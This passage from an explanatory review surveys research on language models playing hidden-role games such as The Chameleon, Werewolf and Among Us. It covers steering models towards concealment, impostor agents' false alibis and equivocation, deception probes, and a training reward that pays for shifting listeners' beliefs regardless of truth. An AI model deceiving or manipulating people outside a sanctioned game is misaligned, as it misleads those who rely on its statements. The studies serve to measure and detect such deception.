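In one sample game, the secret was "industrial revolution" and the four players said "factory", "steam", "textiles" and "coal". One of these clues came from the chameleon, but all four fit. When Karabag and colleagues showed a GPT-4.1 chameleon only the first clue from a group of GPT-4.1 players, it guessed the secret about 85 per cent of the time. With all three of the group's clues, that rose to about 95 per cent. A simpler method, which only counted how often each clue appeared with each candidate word in web searches, was right about 40 per cent of the time after one clue from GPT-4o, compared with 6 per cent for a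 random guess.

When the chameleon saw each clue on its own, later clues revealed less than earlier ones. Karabag and colleagues suggest that the models may notice that the group has already revealed too much and become more careful. A simpler explanation is that the first speaker takes the most obvious word and leaves the others with weaker associations.

### Making a model more secretive

Karabag and colleagues then tried to make Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 conceal more. They added an instruction to choose clues at a given level from 1, "very cryptic and concealing", to 10, "highly information-revealing". Just before each model gave its clue, they recorded the activity in its middle layers as a long list of numbers. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which this activity varied most. Across 700 games, the activity's position along the main direction varied with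 the requested level.

To steer a model, the researchers took its average activity at level 3 and subtracted its average activity at level 9. The difference points towards concealment. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activity in new games without the instruction. Data from four games in a single category were enough to calculate the direction.

| Group's model | Finds the chameleon | Chameleon guesses the secret | Group wins |
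|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1, unchanged | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1, told to use level 1 | 22% | 68% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1, steered | 21% | 48% | 11% |
| Qwen3, unchanged | 38% | 71% | 11% |
| Qwen3, told to use level 1 | 40% | 68% | 13% |
| Qwen3, steered | 41% | 56% | 18% |

The instruction hardly affected Qwen3. It made Llama more secretive, but the group then found the chameleon only half as often, so it won about as rarely as before. Steering further reduced the chameleon's correct guesses for both models. The steered Llama group was no better than chance at finding the chameleon, which still guessed the secret nearly half the time. The steered Qwen3 group did better because it found the chameleon as often as before. Neither model's win rate reached 23 per cent, and with only about 100 games behind each result, the increases in wins could easily be due to chance. Against a GPT-5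 chameleon, the steered groups won only 7 and 3 per cent of games.

The clues suggest that steering didn't help Llama more because it made them less informative to everyone, including Llama's allies. For Machu Picchu, the unchanged model gave "Inca", "Andes" and "Peru", while the steered model gave "mountain", "fog" and "terrain", which are vaguer but still sensible. For Burger King, the clues changed from "Whopper", "bun" and "patty" to "sandwich", "fries" and "vessel", and "vessel" has no obvious connection to Burger King. For the Bronze Age, the steered model gave "tribes", "nomads" and "migration", which fit the Stone Age at least as well.

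The experiment shows that the direction affects which clue a model chooses, and that Llama can produce less revealing clues than it normally does. It is weaker evidence about why Llama doesn't produce them unprompted. Without an instruction, Llama's activity resembled its activity at about level 6. Karabag and colleagues conclude that models think they are striking a balance but underestimate how much others can infer. But the level describes how the model responds to a scale in its prompt and doesn't measure what it expects a listener to infer. A model that says the first word it associates with the secret, without considering the chameleon, might show the same activity.

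Steering Llama also took a strength of 16, although a strength of 6 covers the whole range that the instructions produced. Steering this strongly could make clues stranger in general as well as more discreet, and steering equally strongly in a random direction would help separate the two effects. Researchers could test the proposed explanation more directly by asking each player to predict the chameleon's guess before giving a clue, then comparing the predictions with the actual guesses.

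The same researchers have not yet confirmed the steering result in their later papers. Their conference summary, *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2026), gives bounds for the two simple kinds of strategy and the results against GPT-5 but has no steering experiment. In a study of models' beliefs in this game, Sobotka and colleagues tried to steer the models towards a different secret word, but the effect was no better than chance. They attribute this to how they built the steering direction. That experiment did not retest the direction for concealment.

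### Separating useful clues from leaky ones

Other researchers have confirmed that models give too much away. A win rate depends on the skill of the voters and the chameleon as well as the quality of the clues, so *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) scores each clue separately. A model receives a category, up to 12 words and the secret, and writes a clue of one to five words. An ally who knows the secret must pick this clue out from five decoys written without knowing the secret. A chameleon who sees only the clue and the list must guess the secret. Three other language models play both parts.

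Utility is the probability the ally assigns to the real clue, rescaled so that chance is 0 and certainty is 100. Leakage is the probability the chameleon assigns to the secret, rescaled the same way. The overall score is utility multiplied by the share of the secret that did not leak, so a clue needs high utility and low leakage to score well. "Fetch" for "dog" has a utility of 100 but a leakage of 99.9, so it scores 0.1. "Rabbit" for "hat" scores much better, because an ally who knows the secret thinks of the magic trick, while an outsider has little reason to.

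| Source of the clues | Utility | Leakage | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 91 | 34 | 59 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| A synonym of the secret | 76 | 71 | 12 |

Newer models still leak, and the relatively small Gemma did better than Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But the table exaggerates the gap between models and people. Avsian and Heck told the models to "strongly hint at the secret word" and to think about what set it apart from the other candidates. They told the human participants to make it hard for an outsider to guess with confidence. They also collected three human clues for each item and counted only the best. Part of the models' leakage may come from following their instructions.

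The ally's task is also easier than in the real game. The decoys are generic terms for the category, so almost any specific clue stands out. In The Chameleon, the false clue comes from a player who has often heard the earlier clues and is trying to blend in.

Avsian and Heck found a method that reduced leakage in some models without changing their internal activity. The model writes a clue and then writes a second clue based on the first. This cut Gemma's leakage from 59 to 26 and its utility from 92 to 63, raising its score from 35 to 41. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 26 to 34. GPT-5.4's leakage rose from 50 to 68, but its utility also rose, and its score barely changed. Some models that leak with an ordinary prompt may therefore be able to give better clues in two steps.

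### Explaining a suspicion can reveal the secret

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play The Chameleon, including the discussion. Five of the models sometimes gave the secret word itself as a clue. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, did so in every game, and in one game all four of its players answered with the secret word, "sleet".

GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never made this mistake when giving clues, but during the discussion GPT-5-mini named the secret in 70 per cent of its games and GPT-4o in 96 per cent. In one game, GPT-5-mini's players hinted at rugby with "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one of them announced that all four clues pointed to rugby. The players had to justify their suspicions, and did so by explaining how the clues fitted the secret while the chameleon listened.

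A chameleon who lost the vote guessed the secret word in 63 per cent of games if someone had named it, and in 15 per cent if nobody had. That 15 per cent is much lower than the 71 to 100 per cent that Karabag and colleagues found without any discussion. Many of the chameleons in *SocialGym* were small models, which may be worse at working out a secret from clues alone.

He and colleagues also found that how well the ten models kept the secret out of their clues had a correlation of 0.85 with their scores on a test of tracking what each participant in a conversation knows. The correlations with tests of general knowledge and reasoning were between 0.34 and 0.51. This fits the idea that models leak the secret when they lose track of who knows what, though ten models are too few to establish it.

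The prompt may partly explain the leaks in discussion. It listed the chameleon among the participants but did not warn the others that the chameleon would read what they wrote. *Multicultural Spyfall* (2026), which uses a similar game about a shared place or thing, gives players much more explicit advice, such as against saying "crew" if the answer is a pirate ship or "patient" if it is a hospital. Running the same models with both kinds of prompt would show how much of the leakage a simple reminder can prevent.

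## What players with hidden roles say, and what others believe

In The Chameleon, one player lacks a fact that all the others share. Werewolf, also known as Mafia, reverses this by letting a few players, the werewolves, know which side everyone is on, while the rest know only their own role. The werewolves kill at night, then join the daytime discussion and vote as if they were villagers. The villagers win if they vote out every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

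In the video game Among Us, players also move around. Crewmates do small tasks in different rooms while a few impostors try to kill them unseen. A player who finds a body can call a meeting, where the survivors talk and vote on whether to eject someone. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting all the impostors. A crewmate may have seen something useful, whereas an ordinary villager in Werewolf has only the deaths, the votes and what other players say.

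### How large the minority can be

*Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) works out how many killers make the game fair. It starts with a version that has no special roles. Villagers know nothing about anyone else, and the killers can copy whatever the villagers do, so the discussion is babbling and reveals nothing about who the killers are. The villagers' best strategy is to remove a player at random. To keep the killers from rigging the draw, all players announce a random number at the same moment, and the total determines who is removed.

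Suppose a lone killer faces eight villagers and the game opens with a vote that removes one player at random. The killer survives that vote with probability 8/9. The vote and the night each remove a villager, so seven players take part in the next vote, then five, then three. The killer survives all four votes with probability 8/9 × 6/7 × 4/5 × 2/3, or about 0.41. In a game with 101 players, the same calculation gives 0.12.

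In large games, quadrupling the number of players roughly halves a lone killer's chance of winning. Braverman and colleagues proved that the two sides have comparable chances when the number of killers grows in proportion to the square root of the number of players, so a fair game with a hundred times as many players needs about ten times as many killers.

If the game adds a single detective, who can secretly check one player each round, the killers then need to be a fixed fraction of all the players to have a comparable chance of winning. Counting the checks helps explain why. Each round removes two players, so half of the n players are gone after n/4 rounds. A detective whom the killers haven't identified has roughly an even chance of lasting that long, and by then it has checked about a quarter of the original players. It can name the players it has cleared so that they can vote together.

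Language models usually play much smaller games, in which villagers who vote at random rarely win. In the nine-player game that Gao and colleagues used, which has three werewolves and starts with a night, random voting alone would give the villagers a one in 32 chance of winning. The villagers therefore depend on their special roles, especially the seer, who is the equivalent of the detective. But the seer's information helps only if the others believe it, and a werewolf can also claim to be the seer.

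### Two players claim to be the seer

Suppose Vera is an ordinary villager in this nine-player game. The other eight players are three werewolves, one seer and four more players on her side. On the first day, Ada says she is the seer, and then Ben says he is. There is only one seer, so at least one of them is lying.

Before anyone speaks, Vera thinks Ada has a 1/8 chance of being the seer and a 3/8 chance of being a werewolf. Suppose she also thinks that a real seer would make this claim with probability 0.8, that a werewolf would make it with probability 0.2, and that nobody else would make it. After Ada's claim, the probability that she is the seer is (1/8 × 0.8) ÷ (1/8 × 0.8 + 3/8 × 0.2) = 0.57, and the probability that she is a werewolf is 0.43. Both have gone up because Ada can no longer be an ordinary villager. This is why Gao and colleagues keep a probability for each role instead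 of a single suspicion score.

Vera must then consider Ben's reply. She thinks a real seer would contradict a false claim with probability 0.9. She estimates that a werewolf would challenge a real seer with probability 0.3, but another werewolf with probability only 0.05, since doing so would put both werewolves under suspicion.

| Ada | Ben | Prior probability | Ada claims | Ben then claims | Vera's belief |
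|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seer | Werewolf | 3/56 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.545 |
| Werewolf | Seer | 3/56 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.409 |
| Werewolf | Werewolf | 6/56 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

Each belief is the product of the three numbers before it, divided by the sum of those products across all three rows. Ben is now a werewolf with probability 0.59 and Ada with probability 0.45. Voting for Ben is better than voting at random, but it has a 41 per cent chance of removing the seer. The villagers could remove Ada and Ben on successive days and be sure of removing at least one werewolf, but they would almost certainly lose the seer as well.

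The result depends heavily on how often Vera expects werewolves to challenge a real seer. If she expects it 90 per cent of the time instead of 30, the probability that Ada is the seer rises from 0.55 to 0.78, even though Ada and Ben say the same things in both cases.

### Vague talk in Among Us

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us with Llama 3.2 in every role. The games had four to eight players and one or more impostors. At each meeting, the survivors spoke for three rounds and then voted.

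Milkowski and Weninger used another model, Gemini, to sort deceptive speech into three kinds. Falsification is a plain lie, such as a false alibi. Concealment leaves out a relevant fact. Equivocation misleads through vagueness, as in "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened". Equivocation made up 91.2 per cent of the deceptive utterances, falsification 2.2 per cent and concealment 0.7 per cent. Gemini could not classify the rest.

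The players made few factual claims of any kind, so the model does not necessarily prefer hinting to lying. In a separate classification, 98 per cent of all utterances were suggestions or requests, such as a proposal to check a certain room. Only 1.7 per cent of the impostors' utterances stated something as a fact. A proposal to check a room can hardly be false, so the players had few chances to lie outright. Milkowski and Weninger also list no category for honest speech, so Gemini may have counted some harmless vagueness as equivocation.

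Games with more ejections contained more equivocation (a correlation of 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. However, they seem to have counted equivocations per game, and games with more ejections also have more meetings and therefore more talk. Equivocations per hundred utterances would better measure how players respond to suspicion.

None of the three kinds of deception reliably predicted who won. The amount of discussion made little difference either. Crews did better when they ejected more players and worse when they faced more impostors. The impostors won most games.

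### Deceiving by movement

An impostor can also mislead without speaking, for example by standing at a task as if working on it. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a three-dimensional version of Among Us built in Minecraft. The agents use models that process images as well as text. Two impostors face six crewmates, and the agents can speak only during meetings.

Ahn and colleagues identified 23 kinds of deceptive act by reading game logs, then had a language model find them in 192 games played by GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B. Their counts add up to 4,124 acts of falsification, 306 of concealment and 62 of equivocation. Falsification makes up 92 per cent of the verbal deception, almost the same share that equivocation had in the text version.

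Different definitions explain part of this reversal. Ahn and colleagues count hedged speech as concealment, while Milkowski and Weninger would probably call much of it equivocation. Ahn and colleagues also count accusations against other players as falsification. But they recorded hundreds of invented alibis and false eyewitness reports too, so definitions don't explain the whole difference. The studies also used different models and prompts. Llama 3.2's vagueness is therefore weak evidence about how language models in general behave in a hidden role.

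The acts most strongly correlated with impostor wins were killing when no witness was near (0.43), fleeing after a kill (0.41), and choosing not to report the body (0.27). The correlations for the various kinds of falsification were 0.21 or lower. Impostors win by killing crewmates, so a measure that counts successful kills will be higher in games they win, whether or not anyone was deceived. The correlations therefore don't show that movement deceives better than speech. Votes also decided very few of these games. The crews won 105 times, 98 of them by finishing their tasks and seven by voting out the impostors.

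In a larger tournament with 12 models, the three best impostors faked tasks an average of 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 for the three worst. In the 192 earlier games, though, faking tasks had almost no correlation with winning. Kimi-K2.5, the second-best impostor in the tournament, relied more on false statements in meetings. Models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crewmates, so general skill at the game probably explains part of the difference between them.

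Ahn and colleagues could study deception only after giving the agents more information. With only a first-person view, impostors killed nobody in ten games because they couldn't keep track of where the others were. So in the main experiments, both sides received a text map showing each player's last known position.

### Whether werewolves sound different

If werewolves had recognisable habits of speech, villagers could catch them without other evidence. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such habits in 150 Chinese Werewolf games among 12 models. They compared only ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers, because a seer reporting a check talks differently from someone with nothing to report.

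Werewolves used slightly more words expressing certainty and slightly more expressing uncertainty, after adjustment for the model and the length of the speech. They also seemed to use more emotional words, but almost all of that difference came from one word, *tai*, meaning "too". One werewolf used it to call two matching seer reports too much of a coincidence, which is a comment on the evidence rather than an expression of emotion. Without that word, the difference fell from 0.139 dictionary matches per 100 words to 0.002.

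People who read 392 of the speeches without knowing the roles noticed clearer differences. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated werewolves 0.42 points higher for explaining themselves too much and 0.32 points higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy. When five language models judged from a single speech whether the speaker was a werewolf or a villager, they were right 61 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

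These are signs of a role and not necessarily of lying. Cui and colleagues didn't check whether any statement was true, and a werewolf can win trust by saying true things. In a separate test, simple text classifiers distinguished werewolves from villagers with 88 per cent accuracy, but they distinguished special roles on the villagers' own side from ordinary villagers with 90 per cent accuracy. High accuracy can therefore come from the different things that different roles have to talk about. (Speeches from the same game could appear in both the training and test data, which may have raised both figures.)

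Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, asked whether language models hide their roles better than people do. They compared 35 games of Mafia among GPT-4o agents with 28 games played by people. GPT-4 Turbo read the transcripts, without being told the roles, and tried to name the two killers. It named at least one killer in 52 per cent of the transcripts from models (against about 38 per cent for random guessing) and 59 per cent of the transcripts from people (against about 40 per cent).

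Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived better than people, but the evidence is weak. The percentages cover 111 and 87 transcripts, many of which are the same game cut off at different days, so a gap of six percentage points could easily be chance. On the fourth day, with only nine and eight transcripts left, the detector did better on the models' games. The conversations were also very different, with GPT-4o averaging 110 words per message and people six. The detector may have struggled with the models' transcripts because every player wrote at length in much the same style.

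### Asking the speaker whether it lied

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) used speakers' own reports to judge whether their statements were deceptive in an eight-player Werewolf game. After each public statement, the speaker privately reported whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted the facts, changed the subject or made something up. Every other player rated how suspicious the statement was, from 0 to 1.

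The software combined these ratings into a running score, weighting the newest rating by 0.7 and the previous score by 0.3. If a listener's score for a player is 0.4 and the listener rates the next statement 0.9, the score rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The score can nearly double after one suspicious remark and then lose most of its value after one innocent-sounding reply.

The results should be treated with caution because the paper's figures contradict each other. The abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31 per cent of werewolves' turns. The main table has only 324 statements, which is ten games' worth at the reported average of 32.4 per game. In that table, werewolves labelled 56 of their own 74 statements (76 per cent) as deceptive, while villagers labelled 107 of their own 150 (71 per cent) as deceptive. If the table is right, these labels barely distinguish werewolves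 from villagers. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often labelled hedging and cautious omissions as deception.

The text also claims that listeners catch invented facts more easily than omissions, but the corresponding table shows that they flagged 58 per cent of omissions and 40 per cent of fabrications. A more plausible finding is that honest players with something to hide can look like werewolves. Average suspicion of the seer fell from 57 per cent to 49 per cent after it revealed its information.

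### When the prompt asks for deception

Some of this deception was requested in the prompt. The prompts in *WOLF* tell werewolves to conceal their identities and mislead the others, so a false statement from a werewolf shows that the model can follow the instruction. Milkowski and Weninger gave their players the rules and objectives but no instructions for lying. However, the impostors' objective was to kill without getting caught, which is hard to do without deceiving the other players.

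Cui and colleagues tested how instructions affect speech by giving six models the same public conversation under different prompts. The models used more words expressing certainty when told to play a werewolf and talk like a villager than when told to play a villager and speak normally. Since the role and the instruction changed together, the test can't show which caused the difference.

Ahn and colleagues compared two prompts, one that taught deceptive tactics with worked examples and one that contained only the rules and the player's role. The difference in impostors' win rates was not statistically significant, and its direction varied between models. The models evidently didn't need to be taught to deceive in order to play impostors. But a model that deceives when the rules reward it might still be honest when honesty serves its assigned goal equally well, and none of these games offers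 that choice.

### What an accusation does to a listener

A model that deceives well may still be easy to deceive. In *Among Us: A Sandbox for Measuring and Detecting Agentic Deception*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) rated models separately as impostors and as crewmates, using a system like the Elo ratings in chess. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning were better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Probes could also detect deception from a model's internal activity, so a lie that other models miss may still leave a trace in the speaker.

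In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual messages affect a listener, which win rates alone don't show. They collected 1,224 suspicions and accusations from 200 seven-player Werewolf games and showed 40 open-weight models the game as one of the surviving villagers had seen it. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (firmly on the village's side) to +3 (firmly a werewolf). It then read the accusation and reported how far each rating should move, again from −3 to +3.

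| Accuser | Prior view of accuser | Change for accused | Change for accuser |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Villager | Trusted | +0.94 | −0.51 |
| Werewolf | Trusted | +0.96 | −0.52 |
| Villager | Distrusted | +0.33 | −0.56 |
| Werewolf | Distrusted | +0.14 | −0.14 |

On average, an accusation made the models more suspicious of the accused and less suspicious of the accuser. Direct accusations raised suspicion of the accused much more than tentative suspicions did.

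A trusted werewolf was as persuasive as a trusted villager. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models accept accusations too readily, but the comparison alone doesn't prove it. The listener can't see the accuser's role, so it should respond the same way to two accusers if it trusts them equally and they say similar things. Its mistake may have come earlier, when it decided to trust a werewolf. It may also give too much weight to the guesses of honest villagers, most of whom have no private evidence.

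The models' response to accusers they distrust is easier to criticise. Werewolves know who their teammates are and have little reason to accuse them. If Vera is fairly sure that Ben is a werewolf, his accusing Cara should usually make her trust Cara more. Instead, the models became slightly more suspicious of the accused. Models with at least 30 billion parameters did better. When a werewolf they distrusted made the accusation, their suspicion rating fell by 0.12 for the accused and rose by 0.47 for the accuser. The small change for the accused may be sensible, because werewolves occasionally accuse a teammate to look innocent.

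Asking a model how much its belief should change may itself encourage it to report a change. Yang and colleagues also showed each model its earlier ratings, which could anchor its new ones. They tested no closed models, and their largest model had 120 billion parameters, so stronger models may resist accusations better.

### From observations to beliefs, and from beliefs to actions

A villager who votes for the wrong player may have misread the discussion, or may have suspected the right player and still voted for someone else. Sobotka and colleagues tried to separate these two failures in The Chameleon, in repeated matrix games against an opponent with a hidden strategy, and in a version of Kuhn poker. In this version, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 ranks and bet for up to three rounds, and the highest remaining card wins.

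To measure beliefs, the researchers compared the models' statements with the output of linear probes. A linear probe predicts a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, from the numbers that represent a model's internal activity just before it chooses an action. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers fitted the weights on games in which they knew the hidden fact and tested them on other games.

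The probes were usually more accurate than the statements, but they might have been computing the answers themselves. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw information in the prompt. It predicted the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves, almost as well as the probe did. But it was near chance for facts that require more computation, such as the game's equilibrium. The model must therefore have done some of that computation before the probe read its activity.

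The models also made errors before they acted, when they updated their beliefs. Suppose one type of opponent plays action A 80 per cent of the time and another plays it 40 per cent of the time. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds in favour of the first type should double. The models' internal beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds, but by too little later. The correlation between actual and correct changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon.

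The task was even harder for the models when it combined several steps. The probes for the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75 per cent of the time when the models only had to match the opponent's moves to one of two stated strategies. Accuracy fell below 65 per cent when each type had one strategy for blue rounds and another for red rounds.

In the second failure, a player's action does not follow from its belief. Suppose action A earns 8 if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B always earns 4. A player who believes that the opponent will play A with probability 0.6 should choose A, which earns 5.6 on average. If the player chooses between A and B at random, it earns only 4.8 on average, although its belief is correct.

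Sobotka and colleagues calculated what the models would have earned in the matrix games if they had always chosen the best action for the belief that the probe decoded. The earlier finding that this would have raised payoffs in about 95 per cent of games comes only from these matrix games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy scores 100, Llama 3.1 scored about 34. It would have scored about 97 if it had acted on its decoded belief.

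Some of this loss may come from failing to compare payoffs rather than from ignoring beliefs about the opponent. In the sample prompt, action B gives the model a payoff of 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent's move, and action A gives 4.2 or 4.4. B is better whatever the opponent does, yet the listed history shows the model choosing A in at least two of eight rounds. If the payoffs are drawn independently at random, one action will be better regardless of the opponent's move in half of all games. The researchers also found that models tended to favour one action's letter over the other's.

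The researchers tested whether beliefs affected actions by steering the models' internal activity towards a different belief. In the matrix games, this moved the models' choices towards the expected ones in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but didn't consistently improve their payoffs.

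In Werewolf, Gao and colleagues had a program track the probability of each role from public events and the player's private information. In 200 pairs of games, putting these probabilities in the players' prompts raised the villagers' win rate from 20.5 to 39 per cent. Yet players took the action the probabilities favoured only about 21 per cent of the time, and giving the probabilities only to the werewolves helped the villagers more than giving them only to the villagers. Gao and colleagues therefore don't claim that better beliefs caused the extra wins.

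### Rewards for listening and speaking

Training can reward a model directly for what it learns from a discussion and for how it changes what others believe. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a version of Among Us played on a two-dimensional grid of rooms.

To train listening, researchers had crewmates predict who the impostor was from what they had seen and heard. The game software records the impostor's identity, so training can raise the probability the model gives to the true impostor. This provides feedback throughout a discussion, whereas a win or loss comes only at the end and depends on many other things.

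To train speaking, they rewarded a message for its effect on the other crewmates. If b is the probability that a living crewmate assigns to the true impostor, the reward is:

reward = sum of b after the message − sum of b before the message

Suppose Red is the impostor, and three crewmates assign it probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A fourth crewmate says it saw Red leave the room where the body was, and the probabilities rise to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Their sum rises from 0.9 to 1.6, so the speaker receives a reward of 0.7. Sarkar and colleagues report that their method doubled the crew's win rate compared with standard reinforcement learning, and that the models learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence.

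The speaking reward depends on what the listeners end up believing, not on whether the message is true. If the fourth crewmate saw nothing but guessed correctly that Red was guilty, an invented sighting would earn the same 0.7. If the sign were reversed, the formula would reward an impostor for making the crew less suspicious of the guilty player. The impostor could do this by lying, staying vague, or drawing attention to a true but misleading fact about someone else.

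Training the listeners provides some protection against false reports. If players report sightings of innocent and guilty suspects equally often, the reports carry no information, and a listener rewarded for correct predictions should learn to ignore them. But if a crewmate invents sightings only when its suspicions are usually right, its reports still help listeners find the impostor, so the same reward trains them to keep believing it. To reward honesty, the training software would have to compare each claim with its record of what the speaker saw.

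## Silence, withholding and concealed plans

A listener can learn from silence in the same way as from a message. Suppose a villager in Werewolf thinks another player has a 3/8 chance of being a werewolf. She expects a werewolf to stay silent through the discussion with probability 0.4 and anyone else with probability 0.2. If the player says nothing, she can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the player is a werewolf to (3/8 × 0.4) ÷ (3/8 × 0.4 + 5/8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.55.

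Silence is difficult to interpret because it is hard to know how often each kind of player stays silent. A quiet player may be hiding something, but it may also have nothing to say, be saving its messages for later, or be slow to reply.

### Evidence that a seller can show or hide

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a seller with good enough evidence can't profit by keeping quiet. If a seller earns a commission on any sale, the buyer ignores the seller's claims. But suppose every seller has a certificate that states the good's true quality. The certificate is free to show, and the buyer can check that it is genuine. The seller can hide it but can't alter it.

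A seller with a sound good will show the certificate and make the sale. The buyer can then infer that a seller who shows no certificate has an unsound good, so the buyer declines. The buyer does as well as if it had inspected every good itself, even though the seller's motives haven't changed.

The argument also works when there are many grades of quality. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the buyer pays whatever quality it expects on average. If nobody shows a certificate, the price is 5, so every seller whose good is worth more than 5 gains by showing one. The goods sold without showing a certificate then range from 0 to 5 and sell for 2.5, so sellers with goods worth more than 2.5 show theirs too. The price without a certificate falls to 1.25, then to 0.63. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the seller of the worst good stays silent,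 and the buyer takes silence to mean the worst quality.

Unravelling stops early if showing the evidence is costly. If showing a certificate costs 1, a seller with a good of quality 2 earns 2 − 1 = 1 by showing it. If all the sellers with lower-quality goods stay quiet, their goods are worth 1 on average, so this seller would also earn 1 by staying quiet. Sellers with goods above 2 therefore show their certificates and those with goods below 2 don't, so the buyer can't tell a good of quality 0.1 from one of quality 1.9. In this example, the cut-off is always twice the cost.

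Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence is also ambiguous when the buyer doesn't know whether the seller has evidence. Suppose certificates are free to show, but a quarter of sellers never received one. In equilibrium, sellers with a certified quality below 3.33 hide their certificates. Half of the goods offered without a certificate then belong to sellers who never received one, and are worth 5 on average. The other half belong to sellers who are hiding one, and are worth 1.67 on average. The buyer therefore pays 3.33 for any good offered without a certificate. A seller who hides a certified quality of 1 gets more than three times what its good is worth, while a seller with a good of quality 8 and no certificate to show gets less than half.

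In most games between language models, agents can't prove anything to each other. A seer in Werewolf can't prove what its inspection found, and it has a good reason to hide the result, since revealing it would make the seer the werewolves' first target. A silent seer looks the same as an ordinary villager with nothing to report. The software could make the seer's evidence checkable by attaching the official record of the inspection to its message. But unravelling also requires that everyone with good evidence wants to show it, and a seer may prefer to stay silent to avoid being killed.

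### Deciding when to speak

In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) let players choose when to speak, as well as what to say, instead of taking turns. In each of 21 online games of Mafia, one language-model agent, using a small Llama 3.1 model, joined 6 to 11 people in a group chat. The model first read the chat and decided whether to send a message or wait. If it decided to send one, a second call to the model wrote it.

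In the daytime votes, the players most often removed whoever had sent the most messages in that discussion. Talking may have made those players look guilty, or they may have talked more because they were already under suspicion and had to answer accusations. Counting only the messages each player sent before anyone accused it could separate the two explanations.

The agent sent 4.3 messages per daytime discussion, close to the human players' 4.5, but the software steered it towards this number. With eight active players, for example, the prompt encourages the model to speak more if it has sent less than an eighth of the messages, and to listen if it has sent more. The similar message counts therefore show that the steering worked, but are no evidence that the model weighed the risks of speaking. Its ability to pass as a person is no evidence of this either, and that ability was limited. The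 human players identified the agent 59.6 per cent of the time, and its messages were more than twice as long as theirs.

*Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) lets agents bid for the right to speak. In *Beyond What to Say*, Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026) point out that bidding has the same weakness as the Mafia agent's scheduler, which is that an agent decides whether to speak before it has worked out what it would say. A werewolf can hardly judge whether a remark will expose it without knowing what the remark is.

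Tanaka and colleagues therefore reversed the order in an agent they built for a Werewolf competition. The competition allows each agent four messages in a ten-minute daily discussion, so an agent that speaks too early may have no messages left when someone accuses it. The agent starts thinking whenever someone else speaks or the chat has been quiet for about ten seconds. It drafts one quick reaction and three ideas it has considered more carefully, and the model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scores each from 1 to 5. The criteria include whether the remark would help the agent's team and whether it might reveal a secret or contradict something the agent said before.

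If nobody in particular is expected to speak, the agent voices the best idea it has considered, provided that idea scores at least 4.0. If another player is expected to answer, the agent interrupts only if its idea scores at least 4.3. When no idea is good enough, it sometimes makes a quick remark instead. It saves its last message of the day for announcing its vote.

In one game, an agent called George was the werewolf, and a player who claimed to be the seer had accused him before the village voted her out. When the chat went quiet the next day, George considered asking another player, Mio, to explain again why she had believed the accuser. This idea scored 4.4, so he asked her. When Mio asked for his own reasons, he replied that a result based on a single statement was weak evidence, and she partly agreed.

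Ten people then watched replays of 60 games, half played by the new agents and half by simpler ones that chose when to speak mainly by whose turn it seemed to be. The new agents had higher average ratings on all six questions about the quality of the conversation, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four people thought the simpler agents' conversations seemed more natural, three chose the new agents', and three called it a tie. Tanaka and colleagues asked about the dialogue and not the play, so the ratings don't show whether better timing wins games. They also don't isolate the effect of timing, because an agent that scores its ideas before speaking also says different things.

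The viewers complained most often that the new agents didn't answer direct questions. The agents probably weren't being evasive, because the software always makes an agent answer when it detects that someone has addressed that agent. Tanaka and colleagues blame the five calls to the language model that each reply required, compared with two for the simpler agents. The conversation may have moved on before an answer was ready, and a player could have mistaken the delay for a sign of guilt.

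### Traders who keep their signals to themselves

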